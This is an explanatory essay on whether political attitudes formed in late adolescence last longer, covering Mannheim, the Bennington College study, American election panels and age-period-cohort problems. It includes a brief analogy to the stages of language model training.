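# The impressionable years: whether values formed in youth last longer, and whether AI training shows the same pattern

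## What the hypothesis claims and why it is hard to test

The impressionable years hypothesis in political psychology holds that people's openness to changing their social and political attitudes is high in late adolescence and early adulthood, roughly from 17 to 25. It then drops soon after and stays low for the rest of life. The underlying question is whether a person's age when they encounter an influence determines how long its effect lasts. On this view, a war or an economic slump can shape a twenty-year-old's opinions for decades but barely change a fifty-year-old's.

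The hypothesis implies that public opinion shifts largely because old people die and younger people with different formative experiences take their place. If it is false, public opinion can shift at any time because people of all ages can change their minds. Researchers have argued over this for decades. The hypothesis is hard to test because several rivals predict rather similar data, and the dispute is about how easily a person's mind changes, which ordinary surveys do not measure.

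### Mannheim and Sears

The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the idea its classic form in a 1928 essay, later published in English as *The Problem of Generations* (1952). He compared real societies with an imaginary one whose members live forever. Its culture would always rest on humanity's earliest experiences, and its members would have to learn to forget. In real societies, forgetting happens as people die and others are born. Newcomers inherit a culture they did not make, and Mannheim called their meeting with it "fresh contact". Adults also have fresh contacts, such as when a peasant moves to town or an emigrant changes country, but he thought the kind that comes with birth could be much more radical because the new attitude belongs to a new person.

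Mannheim argued that early experiences have a lasting influence because they come first. They form a "natural view of the world", and people interpret all later experiences as confirming or contradicting it. In his account, older people have a framework of past experience that determines in advance where each new event fits. Young people have less of this framework, so a new situation can shape their basic attitudes directly.

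In Mannheim's account, the deepest layer of a person's outlook forms in childhood, absorbed without teacher or pupil noticing. Questioning begins around 17, when a person starts to experiment with life, though he thought even radical youth movements rework only the uppermost layer. He borrowed an indicator for the end of the process from the linguist Antoine Meillet, who held that a person's spoken language and dialect no longer change after 25. He also thought that in a fast-changing society, old people may become more adaptable in some matters than the generation just below them.

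Mannheim's own version of the hypothesis would be hard to test. He thought that people who spend their lives rejecting the outlook of their youth are still determined by it, because they define their views against it. His theory therefore fits both people who keep their early views and people who reverse them. He also did not expect people who were young together to agree. He counted Germans who were young around 1810 as one generation, whether they became conservatives or liberals, and called the opposed camps "generation units". A survey average for the whole age group could show no effect even if a shared youth had shaped everyone in it.

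In 1983, the American psychologist David Sears stated the hypothesis in a form that survey results can contradict. According to his statement, quoted in the essay *How are an individual's political values formed?*, people in late adolescence and early adulthood are unusually vulnerable to attitude change, whatever the attitude concerns, but only under strong pressure. People at other ages resist such pressure. A generational effect appears when one massive pressure, such as an unpopular war, affects many people of the vulnerable age at once. A quiet decade should therefore leave no distinctive generation, so the absence of one after such a decade is not evidence against the hypothesis.

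The same essay quotes a small illustration from a 2011 article by Osborne, Sears and Valentino. During a presidential election year, adolescents' party attachments and views of the candidates became firmer, but their less visible political attitudes did not. There was no further gain in the quiet year after the campaign. Their parents' party attachments did not become firmer.

In *Childhood and Adult Political Development* (2003), Sears and Levy gave psychological reasons to expect an impressionable period. Young people encounter politics for the first time just when they are looking for an identity. Attitudes also strengthen with practice, and young adults have had few campaigns and votes in which to exercise a party loyalty. These reasons do not all imply the same pattern of change with age. Practice accumulates election by election, so on its own it would harden attitudes slowly over a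 lifetime, with no sharp drop in openness to change at 25.

### The rival curves

*Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) sets out the competing hypotheses about whether and how susceptibility changes with age. Susceptibility here means how much a person's attitude moves in response to a given influence.

| Hypothesis | Susceptibility as age increases |
|---|---|
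| Impressionable years | High until about 25, then a sharp drop, then low and flat |
| Increasing persistence | High at 18, then a gradual slope downwards to the end of life |
| Life stages | High in youth, low in middle age, high again in old age |
| Lifelong openness | Appreciably above zero at every age; the shape is left open |
| Early persistence | Already very low when adulthood begins, and low from then on |

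The idea that people change little after childhood once had wide support. In 1955 the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly remarked that hereditarians, environmentalists and orthodox psychoanalysts would all expect no major change in personality after the first few years of life. *The Primacy Principle* (1976), an article by Searing, Wright and Rabinowitz, set out the assumptions behind the political version of this idea: people learn their basic political orientations in childhood, this learning shapes any later changes, and the later changes are small.

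According to the increasing persistence hypothesis, attitudes become harder to change with age because every relevant experience adds some weight to them, and because people settle among friends who have lived similar lives and see the world in a similar way. Defenders of the impressionable years hypothesis argue instead that a person's views become fixed after early experiences such as the first vote, the first full-time job and perhaps military service. The life stages hypothesis combines these explanations, but adds that people become easier to persuade again near the end of life, as friends who shared their opinions die, old roles fall away, and weaker cognitive skills make it harder to argue back.

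Lifelong openness is more about how susceptible people are to change overall than about how susceptibility varies with age, so it is compatible with a dip in middle age. Visser and Krosnick also list the possibility that susceptibility is unrelated to age, as a sort of null hypothesis.

The impressionable years and increasing persistence hypotheses both predict that people's values change readily at 20 and rarely at 80. Between those ages, the first predicts that openness to change drops early and then stays low, while the second predicts a gradual decline throughout life. A study that compares only students with pensioners therefore cannot distinguish the two. Testing the impressionable years hypothesis against the life stages hypothesis requires data on people over 60, because the life stages hypothesis predicts that openness to change rises again in old age.

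Authors also disagree about when the impressionable years begin and end. *Political Socialisation and the Making of Citizens* (Neundorf and Smets, 2016) gives 17 to 25 as the traditional span and notes that the field lacks a clear definition. It cites work by Bartels and Jackman that puts peak sensitivity between 7 and 17, and an estimate by Ghitza and Gelman of 14 to 24. Sears and Levy extend the period to the late twenties. The choice of dates affects which hypothesis a finding supports. If a survey shows lasting effects from an event at age 12, that supports the impressionable years under Bartels and Jackman's range, but early persistence under the traditional one.

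### Attitudes, values and party identification

An attitude is a leaning for or against a particular thing, such as a candidate, a law or a group of people. A value is a more general standard of what is desirable, such as equality or obedience, and it bears on many attitudes. A person can drop an attitude and keep the value behind it, for instance by turning against a welfare programme after learning that it does not reach the poor. It is harder to picture someone dropping a value and keeping the attitude based on it. This is one reason to suspect that values last longer, but testing that requires measuring both.

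Most of the evidence concerns attitudes, and Visser and Krosnick note that earlier tests of these hypotheses had always used social and political ones. A result about opinions on foreign policy or race does not necessarily apply to values, even though Sears said that content makes no difference.

Party identification, the sense of being a Democrat or a Republican, fits neither definition neatly. As Neundorf and Smets recount, political scientists first treated it as an identity that a child can acquire before understanding politics. Later scholars proposed that it works more like a running judgement of how well governments perform, above all on the economy. If a 55-year-old voter leaves a party after a recession, the voter has given up a lifelong identity under the first view, but has only updated that judgement under the second.

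### Stability, susceptibility and exposure

A panel study interviews the same people repeatedly to measure stability, or how well a person's attitude at one time predicts their attitude later. Random error in survey answers makes stability harder to measure, as analysts of the American election panels found. Even a perfect measure of stability would not isolate susceptibility to change, because stability also depends on exposure, the number of attitude-changing influences a person meets.

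Suppose, for illustration, that every challenge to an opinion has a 5 per cent chance of overturning it, whatever the person's age. A student who meets ten such challenges in a year has a 40 per cent chance of changing at least once, while a settled fifty-year-old who meets two has a chance of just under 10 per cent. The student's attitudes will look far less stable, although the two are equally susceptible. Young people do tend to have more new experiences. They leave home, start work, find partners, and sometimes live among people with quite different politics, as students at Bennington College did in the 1930s.

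One remedy is to ask people what has happened to them. Visser and Krosnick describe a study by Tyler and Schuller (1991) that did this and found that some experiences that could change attitudes were more common among younger adults. The link between having a good or bad experience and later holding a matching attitude was strongest among older people, so Tyler and Schuller concluded that they were more susceptible to change. Visser and Krosnick were not persuaded, because a person who expects bad treatment may provoke it, see it where others would not, or remember it selectively. If older people do this more, the link is weak evidence of how easily they change.

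To hold exposure constant, which no panel does, Visser and Krosnick gave all respondents the same reason to change their minds. In 1996 interviewers telephoned 1,511 American adults, described an invented war and asked whether the United States should send troops. They then asked whether respondents would change sides if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and about 46 per cent said yes. Willingness fell with age. When Visser and Krosnick fitted a parabola instead of a straight line, their coefficients put the lowest point at about 62, with a slight rise afterwards that was only marginally significant. However, the study recorded what people said they would do, and a parabola cannot show a sudden drop at 25 even if there is one.

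Age groups also differ in education, sex and race. In 1952, 18 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 24 had completed a year or more of college; by 1993, 45 per cent had. Better educated people change their political attitudes less readily, so young people's attitudes can look more stable than their age alone would make them. Women and white people tend to live longer, so they make up a larger share of the oldest respondents.

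Many early studies compared the averages of birth cohorts (people born in the same span of years) across successive surveys instead of using panels. Averages hide change when as many people move left as move right. Searing, Wright and Rabinowitz checked their cohort figures for 1956 to 1960 against a panel from the same years and found that the cohort method understated change in party identification by 11 per cent.

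### Age, period and cohort

Suppose that surveys in 1980 and 2000 measure tolerance on a scale from 0 to 100, with these invented averages:

| Born | Score in 1980 | Score in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 40 (age 50) | 50 (age 70) |
| 1950 | 50 (age 30) | 60 (age 50) |
| 1970 | not interviewed | 70 (age 30) |

Every cohort gains 10 points in twenty years, and every cohort stands 10 points above the one born twenty years earlier. Three causes could be at work. Ageing may change people. A period effect may touch everyone at about the same time, whatever their age. Or a cohort may carry a lasting difference from its youth, which is what the impressionable years hypothesis predicts when the times have pressed hard on the young. At least three accounts fit the table exactly:

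| Account | Points per year of age | Points per calendar year | Points per later year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing has no effect | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| The times have no effect | +0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Year of birth has no effect | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |

The accounts differ on nearly everything of interest. In the last one, the cohorts do not differ at all, and aging makes people less tolerant while changes in society push tolerance up for everyone.

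The same problem arises for any score modeled as a constant plus *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year. Adding any number *k* to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* changes the predicted score by *k* × (age − survey year + birth year). This change is always zero because age equals survey year minus birth year, so every prediction stays the same. Setting *k* = 0.5 turns the first account into the second, and *k* = −0.5 turns the first into the third. Interviewing more people does not help, and neither does following the same people over time, because their age and the survey year increase together.

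Neundorf and Smets, for example, plot the share of Americans who wanted laws against marriage between black and white people, from 1972 to 2004, for four birth cohorts. The lines fall roughly in parallel, with the oldest cohort always highest. Neundorf and Smets interpret the shared decline as a period effect and the gaps as the result of different upbringings before and after the civil rights movement. This is sensible, but it relies on historical knowledge, because the lines would look the same if people had instead become more tolerant with age and the cohorts differed even more than they seem to.

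The ambiguity affects only straight-line trends. A bend in the trend, such as a jump confined to people born in a few years, stays the same whatever the value of *k*. So researchers look for abrupt events, look for people of the same age in the same year with different histories, or make and defend an assumption about one of the three slopes.

### How a language model's training resembles a life, and where it does not

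Similar questions about timing arise for language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots. Developers train these networks in stages, each of which adjusts the many numbers, called weights, that determine a network's output. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Midtraining is a shorter stage near the end of pretraining that uses selected data. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on preferences between answers. Fine-tuning is any further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data, and a company may do it long after the original developer has finished.

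This training sequence loosely resembles a person's upbringing, with years of indiscriminate absorption followed by selected schooling and then instruction in how to behave. If networks had a counterpart to Mannheim's layers, values learned in pretraining would continue to influence what the model learned later. The latest training could just as plausibly overwrite what came before. The comparison is imperfect because a network has no ageing body and developers set how far each batch of data moves the weights. They commonly use smaller steps towards the end of a stage, so a model may become less susceptible to change only because of that setting. However, developers can vary the timing of exposure while keeping its content the same, by training two copies of a model on the same texts and placing the value-shaping ones early for one copy and late for the other.

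## Bennington College: students of the 1930s followed for fifty years

Bennington College in rural Vermont opened in the early 1930s as an experimental college for women. Most of its students came from rich, conservative families, and many became considerably more left-wing while they were there. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who taught at Bennington from 1934 to 1941, measured the change as it happened and studied the same women again in about 1960. He and younger colleagues contacted them once more in the 1980s. The project is classic evidence for the impressionable years hypothesis. It also produced a rival explanation of why views formed in youth last, which does not assume that the mind becomes harder to change.

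### A conservative intake at a liberal college

Converse (1994), in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, writes that Newcomb joined the Socialist Party in the worst years of the Depression and accepted the Bennington post because he believed in progressive education. He realised how upper-class the students were only after he moved. He soon saw the college as a natural experiment, a situation that resembles an experiment though no researcher arranged it. The college took young women out of conservative homes and put them among liberal teachers when economic distress had made radical reform a common topic.

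*Student Thought Analyzed* (Mintz, 1941), a student newspaper article from December 1941, preserves much of Newcomb's account. According to the article, Bennington had about 250 students, a president who was a liberal social scientist, and a faculty intent on acquainting students with the contemporary world. Newcomb called the students' loyalty to the college the most intense he had ever seen. In 1936 they sent two ambulances to the government side in the Spanish Civil War.

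Newcomb asked every student at the college between 1935 and 1938 to take part, and gave them attitude questionnaires three or four times a year. His main scale measured political and economic progressivism, which in practice meant support for the kind of change the New Deal had brought, such as legal protection for trade unions, public relief for the poor and government control of business. He also interviewed students, their counsellors and the college psychiatrist.

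The women became more liberal as they went through college, whatever year they entered. Newcomb had some evidence that a national shift to the left did not explain this by itself. He told Mintz that comparable students at nearby Williams and Skidmore arrived conservative and were only slightly liberal when they left. Other psychologists' research at about 50 colleges over 15 years had also found that students became only slightly more liberal between entrance and graduation.

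A straw poll at Vassar, also a women's college, gives another rough comparison. In October 1936, 916 students voted. Sixty per cent chose Alf Landon, the Republican candidate for president, and 28 per cent chose Franklin Roosevelt. The faculty members who voted preferred Roosevelt, so having teachers who favoured the New Deal was evidently not enough to persuade most students to support it. The poll does not show whether students' views had changed since they arrived, so it cannot measure how much more Bennington changed its students than Vassar did.

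The averages could also have shifted without anyone changing her mind if conservative students were more likely to leave the college or the study. Newcomb considered this and thought it unlikely to have distorted his results.

Students generally became more liberal, but how many did so is less certain. Mintz wrote that the great majority lost their conservatism. Later analysis found a smaller shift, according to 2008 seminar notes on *Political Attitudes over the Life Span*, the 1991 book by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb that covers the whole project. About 60 per cent of the women from conservative families stayed Republican, while about 90 per cent of those from liberal families stayed liberal. The two accounts may be compatible, since a woman could come to favour public relief and union rights and still keep her family's party.

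### Who changed: the college as a reference group

Newcomb also wanted to know why some students changed a lot and others hardly at all. He asked students to name the five they considered most representative of the college, and found that the more liberal a student was, the more often others chose her. Converse reports that change was greatest among the students who were most involved in college affairs and most respected by their peers. Newcomb told Mintz that the students who changed least were absorbed in their own concerns or resented community life. Very few arrived liberal and turned conservative, and he thought those few were usually reacting against liberal but domineering parents.

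Newcomb's explanation relies on the idea of a reference group, a group whose standards a person uses to judge what to think and how well they are doing. The person need not belong to the group. Hyman (1960) stressed that people can choose from a much wider range of groups than those they meet face to face, so researchers have to find out which groups a person refers to rather than assume they know. Katz and Lazarsfeld stated that members of a group adopt its approved attitudes to the extent that it serves them as a positive point of reference, and that members who deviate too far lose status.

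Bennington students did not all care equally about the college's approval. On Newcomb's account, a student who wanted standing in the community and some independence from her parents had a reason to adopt the community's politics, while one who still looked mainly to her family had little reason to. This explains how classmates could spend four years with the same teachers and leave with such different politics.

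Two details support this account over the simpler idea that students learned liberalism in class. The political views of students who studied literature or social science grew only slightly apart from those of students who studied science or music, although politics must have come up far more often in social science courses. Newcomb also said that at other colleges, such as Williams and Skidmore, the most prominent students were more likely to be the most conservative. Student leaders seem to have held views close to those their own college approved of.

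The link between popularity and liberalism does not show which came first. Some students may have become liberal to be accepted, and others may have been accepted because they were already liberal. Newcomb's repeated questionnaires help because they recorded change in the same women, but he could not experimentally vary how much they cared about the college.

### Why a correlation of .50 can mean more stability than one of .42

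The correlation between the women's attitudes in 1935 and in 1938 was about .42, and between 1938 and 1960 it was about .50. A correlation of 1 would mean that earlier scores predicted later ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 that they did not predict them at all. If every student had moved left by the same amount, the correlation would have been 1, because the gaps between them would not have changed. The .42 therefore reflects how unevenly the women moved, which fits the finding that some were far more involved in the college than others.

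The two figures are similar, but the second covers 22 years and the first only three. Correlations usually shrink as the interval grows, because people have more time to change. If we assume for simplicity that attitudes lose the same proportion of their predictive power every year, a correlation of .42 after three years implies about .75 for a single year (.75 × .75 × .75 is about .42). At that rate, the correlation after 22 years would be about .002, and a woman's views in 1938 would be useless for predicting her views in 1960. The actual correlation was .50, which implies about .97 a year.

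Random error in the answers lowers both correlations. But both use the 1938 answers, so error could explain the difference between them only if the 1935 answers were much noisier than the 1960 ones. The women's attitudes therefore very probably became more stable after college.

Converse reports that liberal views persisted to 1960 as clearly among the women who had become liberal at college as among those who had arrived liberal. This fits poorly with the early persistence hypothesis. If conservative values from childhood had persisted beneath the converts' liberalism, the converts should have given up that liberalism after college, and more often than classmates whose upbringing and education had both been liberal.

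However, part of the rise from .75 to .97 must reflect less exposure to pressure to change their views. Few of the women can have met an influence as concentrated in the following 22 years as Bennington, where politics was a constant topic and liberal views brought respect. The correlations cannot show how much of the rise, if any, came from a change in the women themselves.

### Persistence from chosen surroundings

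Newcomb used social approval to explain both why the women became liberal and why they stayed liberal. If they had changed because they valued the approval of a liberal community, they should have stayed liberal for as long as the people who mattered to them approved. He thought they largely secured that approval themselves by choosing husbands and friends after college who supported their new views, which helped sustain those views into middle age.

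The graduates' stable views therefore don't necessarily show that they became harder to persuade with age. Suppose two women are liberal at 22 and still liberal at 44, but one has spent two decades arguing with conservative neighbours while the other has hardly met a conservative. A panel study would record the same stability for both, though only the first has shown any resistance to change. If most Bennington graduates were like the second woman, they may have remained open to change all their lives, and different friends at 40 might have changed their minds.

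Youth would still matter on this account, because people in their early twenties tend to choose a partner, a line of work and a circle of friends within a few years. Their views at that time influence those choices, and so affect which opinions they hear for decades. Views adopted at 35, after most of those choices, would have less chance to shape the social circle that could reinforce them. They would then fade sooner, even if the person was as easy to persuade at 35 as at 20.

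We can separate these explanations by looking at the women whose later surroundings were conservative. They should have drifted back if their liberal views depended on the company they chose, and held firm if their minds had set. In *Whither Political Socialization Research?* (1990), Sears treated moves between social environments with conflicting norms as such a test. He counted the Bennington follow-up as evidence of continuity across environments, and cited similar findings from a more rigorous 1986 study by Miller and Sears. That favours real resistance to change. However, these women were not a random selection. A woman who cared deeply about politics would have been less likely to marry a man who disagreed with her, and a half-hearted liberal might not have minded. Some of those who drifted back could have been weakly committed all along, and those who held firm may have had liberal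 friends elsewhere.

A study of civil rights volunteers has a better comparison group. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), McAdam traced 330 people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, including 212 who took part and 118 who did not turn up. Their application forms showed that the two groups had been alike in many respects beforehand, and that both had been politically active. Afterwards the participants were much more active than the no-shows, and remained more active in the long run. Those who kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active. Newcomb's account predicts this, though the most committed volunteers would also have had the most reason to keep in touch.

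The last round of the Bennington study took up the same problem. In a grant proposal listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team planned telephone interviews with about 400 surviving graduates to relate the women's views to their marriages, jobs and children, and to examine how social support contributed to the stability of those views. A companion proposal on Grantome called for comparing the women's answers with national election surveys from 1952 to 1984. The 1960 follow-up had needed such a comparison, because members of a group can keep the same political ranking relative to one another while the whole country, including them, moves left or right.

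### How far one college can carry the argument

The national surveys could show how other Americans had changed, but the study had no real control group of similar young women kept out of Bennington by chance. The students and their parents had chosen a new, experimental college. Even a conservative family that did so may have been less conservative, or more willing to see a daughter change, than one that sent her to Vassar. The study also covers only well-off women at one tiny college during the Depression.

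Newcomb was part of the influence he was measuring, since he helped organise student political groups at Bennington and a teachers' union. Students who answered his questionnaires several times a year may have known which answers he hoped for. Politeness to a teacher could have made the change during college look larger than it was, but it is a poor explanation for what the same women told him in 1960.

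Self-selection makes it hard to know how far Bennington would have changed an ordinary student's views. It weakens the finding that views acquired in college lasted less seriously, because the women who had changed did not change back. For the impressionable years hypothesis, the most serious limit is the lack of an older comparison group. Without one, the study cannot show that fifty-year-olds would have changed less after four years at Bennington.

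### What college does to political views now

Bennington was never typical, as Newcomb insisted, and much larger recent studies find smaller changes. In *Clarifying the Diploma Divide* (*Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 2026), Prinzing and Vazquez compared the political labels that students chose as freshmen and as seniors. Dolan (2026) reports in *The diploma divide is real* that 361,704 students at 740 institutions, graduating between 1994 and 2019, placed themselves on a five-point scale from left to right. About 58 per cent gave the same answer both times, and the rest moved slightly left on average. The average shift was almost zero among those who graduated in the mid-1990s and grew in later classes.

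Conservative students tended to move left and liberal ones slightly right. Any short scale would produce some of this movement, since a person at one end can only move inwards, but the conservatives moved further, which is more informative. English and arts students moved left the most, while business and engineering students moved right. This division by subject is sharper than the one Newcomb found, perhaps because few modern campuses are as close-knit as Bennington was.

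The type of institution made very little difference. This need not contradict Newcomb's claim that the atmosphere of a college matters more than family background, because Prinzing and Vazquez compared categories such as public and private, or more and less selective, and each of these contains colleges with very different political climates. The average for small private colleges would hide the effect of a present-day Bennington on its students.

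The effect of college also seems to depend on the period and the issue, as the reference-group account would lead one to expect. Newcomb's students moved left on economic questions. In two long-running national surveys, Prinzing and Vazquez found that for half a century graduates had been further left than other Americans on social issues but slightly more conservative on economic ones. Graduates began to call themselves liberal more often than other people only in the 2010s.

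Prinzing and Vazquez had no comparison group of young people outside college, so the leftward drift might be an ordinary part of growing up. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Joshua Isen and colleagues that had such a group. It followed 2,769 young people from Minnesota families at ages 17, 24 and 29, and measured traditionalism, meaning support for strict moral standards and respect for conventional authority. At 17, the future university students were slightly more traditional than the others. Over the next twelve years they became less traditional, while those who never attended college became slightly more so, which suggests that age alone does not explain the students' change, at least on this measure.

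Childhood intelligence scores were unrelated to traditionalism at 17, but higher scores predicted a larger move away from it only among those who went to college. Isen and colleagues took this as a sign that professors and courses mattered more than classmates, because earlier research suggests that intelligent people are better at resisting peer pressure. That inference is indirect, and Bennington gives a reason to doubt it, since the most respected students there were the ones whose views had changed most. The researchers also offered an explanation much closer to Newcomb's, that able students may be quicker to notice which views carry prestige on campus and may adjust their own to match.

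Early marriage and parenthood could explain some of the difference between the two groups, since both are more common among people who don't go to college and may encourage conventional values. The last interviews took place when the participants were 29, which is too early to tell whether the graduates' new outlook will last as the Bennington women's did.

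## American election panels: measuring stability at each age

The Bennington study followed students but no older adults, so it could not show whether fifty-year-olds would have held on to their views more firmly. Researchers at the University of Michigan ask American voters of every age the same questions around national elections. Some of these surveys are panel studies, which interview the same people more than once. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) used three of these panels to test the impressionable years hypothesis against its closest rival, the increasing persistence hypothesis. This rival hypothesis says that people gradually become more resistant to change throughout life.

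The panels followed 1,132 people from 1956 to 1960, 1,320 from 1972 to 1976, and 769 during 1980. Krosnick and Alwin divided them into seven age groups, the youngest aged 18 to 25. They analysed 50 survey items in one study and 18 in another, so the results do not depend on a few topical questions. The results also do not depend on one generation, because the youngest respondents in the three panels were born between about 1931 and 1962, and those who were 18 to 25 in 1956 were 34 to 41 by 1972.

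The election studies covered private households and left out people living in college dormitories or serving in the military, most of whom are young. Visser and Krosnick note that these people may be more resistant to change than others their age, because they are better educated or have strong social networks. Leaving them out would then make young adults look too changeable. But it could also make them look too stable, since Bennington students lived at the college and changed a great deal there.

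### Separating real change from careless answers

Someone who supports foreign aid in 1956 and opposes it in 1958 may have had a change of heart, or may have misheard the question or picked an answer at random. As Alwin and Krosnick (1991) stress in an article on the reliability of survey questions, nobody can observe an attitude directly, so analysts have to infer it from answers that contain error. The model behind the panel estimates has two equations:

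- answer = true attitude + error
- true attitude now = stability × earlier true attitude + change

The first equation gives an item's reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude. In the second equation, if stability were 1 and the change term were zero, everyone would keep the same position relative to everyone else. The change term covers changes in people's attitudes that their earlier attitudes do not predict.

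Two interviews are not enough to estimate both quantities. They yield a single correlation, and a low one could mean that people changed their minds or that they answered carelessly. A third interview yields two more correlations. If reliability is the same each time and all scores are standardised, the model implies:

| Interviews compared | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| First and second | reliability × stability from first to second |
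| Second and third | reliability × stability from second to third |
| First and third | reliability × both stabilities |

Dividing the correlation between the first and third interviews by the correlation between the second and third gives the stability from the first interview to the second. This works because random error lowers all three correlations by the same proportion, however far apart the interviews are, while real change accumulates. If each pair of neighbouring interviews correlates at .47 and the first and third correlate at .40, stability is .40 ÷ .47, or about .85, and reliability is .47 ÷ .85, or about .55.

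The model assumes that errors at one interview are unrelated to errors at the next. If a respondent misreads a question the same way every time, the model treats the misreading as part of a stable attitude. The model also assumes that a respondent's next attitude depends only on their most recent one. This assumption does not hold under the settled dispositions model, in which adults drift from a fixed baseline and then return to it.

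### Small differences, mostly before the mid-thirties

In the first of Krosnick and Alwin's two studies, average stability was .85 among people aged 18 to 25, .88 among those aged 26 to 33, and between .90 and .94 in the five older groups. Stability levelled off by the mid-thirties, which fits the impressionable years hypothesis better than the increasing persistence hypothesis, under which it would keep rising through middle age and beyond. However, the rise from .85 to .88 to .90 looks short and gradual rather than like a sudden jump at 25, and groups spanning eight years can't show exactly when it ends.

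The estimates are roughly consistent with the raw data. In the youngest group, stability was estimated at .85 and reliability at about .55, so the model predicts a raw correlation of .85 × .55, or about .47. The observed figure was .44. An exact match is unlikely because these figures are averages over many items, and the average of products usually differs from the product of the averages. According to the model, most of the gap between .44 and 1 comes from noise in the answers rather than from young people changing their opinions between interviews.

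Correcting for error matters even more at the other end of life. In a large panel survey, Sears had found in 1981 that the raw correlations for racial attitudes were lowest among very young and very old adults, as the life stages hypothesis predicts. Krosnick and Alwin also found a drop among their oldest respondents, but these people's answers were less reliable, and this accounted for the drop. An invented example shows how that can happen:

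| Group | Stability | Reliability | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | .85 | .55 | .47 |
| Old adults | .92 | .45 | .41 |

Judged by the raw correlations, the old people here seem more changeable, although their true attitudes are more stable.

The difference between young and older adults in the real data was small. Krosnick and Alwin reported a *d* (the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations) of about .2, which they said was not huge. If two bell-shaped distributions are that far apart, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one only about 56 per cent of the time. Even the youngest adults mostly kept their positions relative to one another from one interview to the next.

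A small difference in stability could still add up to much more reshuffling of young adults' attitudes by the end of the impressionable years. Suppose that each coefficient covers two years, the interval between interviews in the two longer panels. Over eight years, a stability of .85 compounds to about .52, and a stability of .92 to about .72. A group's attitudes at 18 would then predict about 27 per cent of the variation in its attitudes at 26, compared with 51 per cent over eight years in middle age.

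Party identification is substantially less stable in young adulthood than in middle age, according to Visser and Krosnick, who cite Alwin and Krosnick's *Aging, cohorts, and the stability of sociopolitical orientations over the life span* (1991), among other sources. Henry and Sears (2009) likewise write that it is typically more stable in middle adulthood, and also among people with some college education.

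Stability also depends on how many reasons to change people encounter, so a gap as small as the one between .85 and .92 might arise simply because young adults encounter somewhat more of them.

### Tyler and Schuller's older respondents

Tyler and Schuller (1991) asked people about their personal dealings with government agencies and found that older people's attitudes changed at least as much as younger people's after these encounters. If that is right, a seventy-year-old who is treated rudely at a government office may lose as much respect for the authorities as a twenty-year-old would, and older people's attitudes may be stable mainly because they have fewer such encounters.

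According to Visser and Krosnick, the study's stability estimates nevertheless fitted the increasing persistence hypothesis. In the same data, older people could therefore look both more stable and more susceptible than the young.

Visser and Krosnick object that people's attitudes may have influenced how they reported their experiences. This weakens the case that people are more susceptible in old age, but it doesn't establish the opposite. An older woman who already distrusts officials may remember a routine delay as an insult, but nobody has shown that older people in the study did this more than younger ones.

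### Giving every age the same reason to change

Visser and Krosnick ran three experiments by telephone, because a representative sample of seventy-year-olds is much easier to reach by phone than to bring to a laboratory. One experiment was about sending troops to an invented war. People who felt warmly towards the United Nations were more willing to switch sides at its request, so the researchers controlled for those feelings as well as education, sex and race. Otherwise, an age difference might only have shown that some generations respect the organisation more.

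A respondent might also say yes to please the interviewer, and young adults may care more about making a good impression. Visser and Krosnick examined this using a 1986 survey of 1,113 adults in the San Francisco Bay area. Interviewers asked about four policies on race: federal spending to help black people, laws against housing discrimination, laws against employment discrimination, and preferential college admission for black students. After each answer, they presented a counterargument. For example, supporters of preferential admission heard that it might mean fewer opportunities for qualified white applicants, while opponents heard that without it hardly any black students might reach the best colleges.

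Seventy-three per cent of respondents said they would change their minds on at least one policy. Those who thought it important to be accepted by others did so more often, but the age pattern remained after Visser and Krosnick adjusted for this. Unlike the election panels, this survey included people in dormitories and the military, so leaving out those groups cannot explain why young adults changed more in this survey.

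The third experiment compared two groups, so no one had to announce a change of mind. In the winter of 1995–96, interviewers asked 505 adults in Ohio whether global warming would be good, bad or neither. They asked a randomly chosen part of the sample this question at the start, and the rest after questions about seven possible consequences, such as changes in sea level, rainfall or animal life. People who were asked about the consequences first were 16 percentage points more likely to call global warming bad. The difference was larger among the young and the old than among the middle-aged.

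All three experiments gave a U-shaped curve when Visser and Krosnick fitted a parabola. The positions and depths below follow from their published coefficients:

| Topic of the experiment | Respondents | Age of least change | Change at that age, compared with age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops for an invented war | 1,511 | about 62 | 15 percentage points lower |
| Policies on race | 1,113 | about 50 | 13 percentage points lower |
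| Global warming | 505 | about 50 | 34 percentage points lower |

The percentages are not directly comparable. In the race experiment, each person had four chances to count as a changer, while the global warming figure is a difference between two groups of people. When Visser and Krosnick combined the experiments, both the overall decline with age and the bend in the curve were statistically very clear but small (*d* = .15 and .12). As in the election panels, age made a real difference but explained little about who changed.

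Each experiment took place at a single time, so Visser and Krosnick could not rule out that the age differences were really differences between cohorts. They noted that their surveys spanned about ten years, and that many panels over three decades had also found more change among the young.

### How firm is the rise in old age?

Visser and Krosnick concluded that their results support the life stages hypothesis and count against the impressionable years and increasing persistence hypotheses. This conclusion depends on a rise in susceptibility to attitude change among older people, for which the evidence is weaker than for a drop after youth.

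They also divided the sample from the troops experiment into five age groups, as most earlier researchers had done with their own samples. The adjusted proportions willing to change were:

| Age | Willing to change |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | 57% |
| 26–35 | 49% |
| 36–50 | 44% |
| 51–65 | 45% |
| 66–97 | 43% |

Willingness fell until about 40 and then stayed flat, with the lowest figure in the oldest group, which is very close to the pattern the impressionable years hypothesis predicts. The other two experiments gave comparable results when Visser and Krosnick divided their samples in this way. Their explanation is that the oldest group contains many more people near 66 than near 90, so its average hides an increase at the very end of life.

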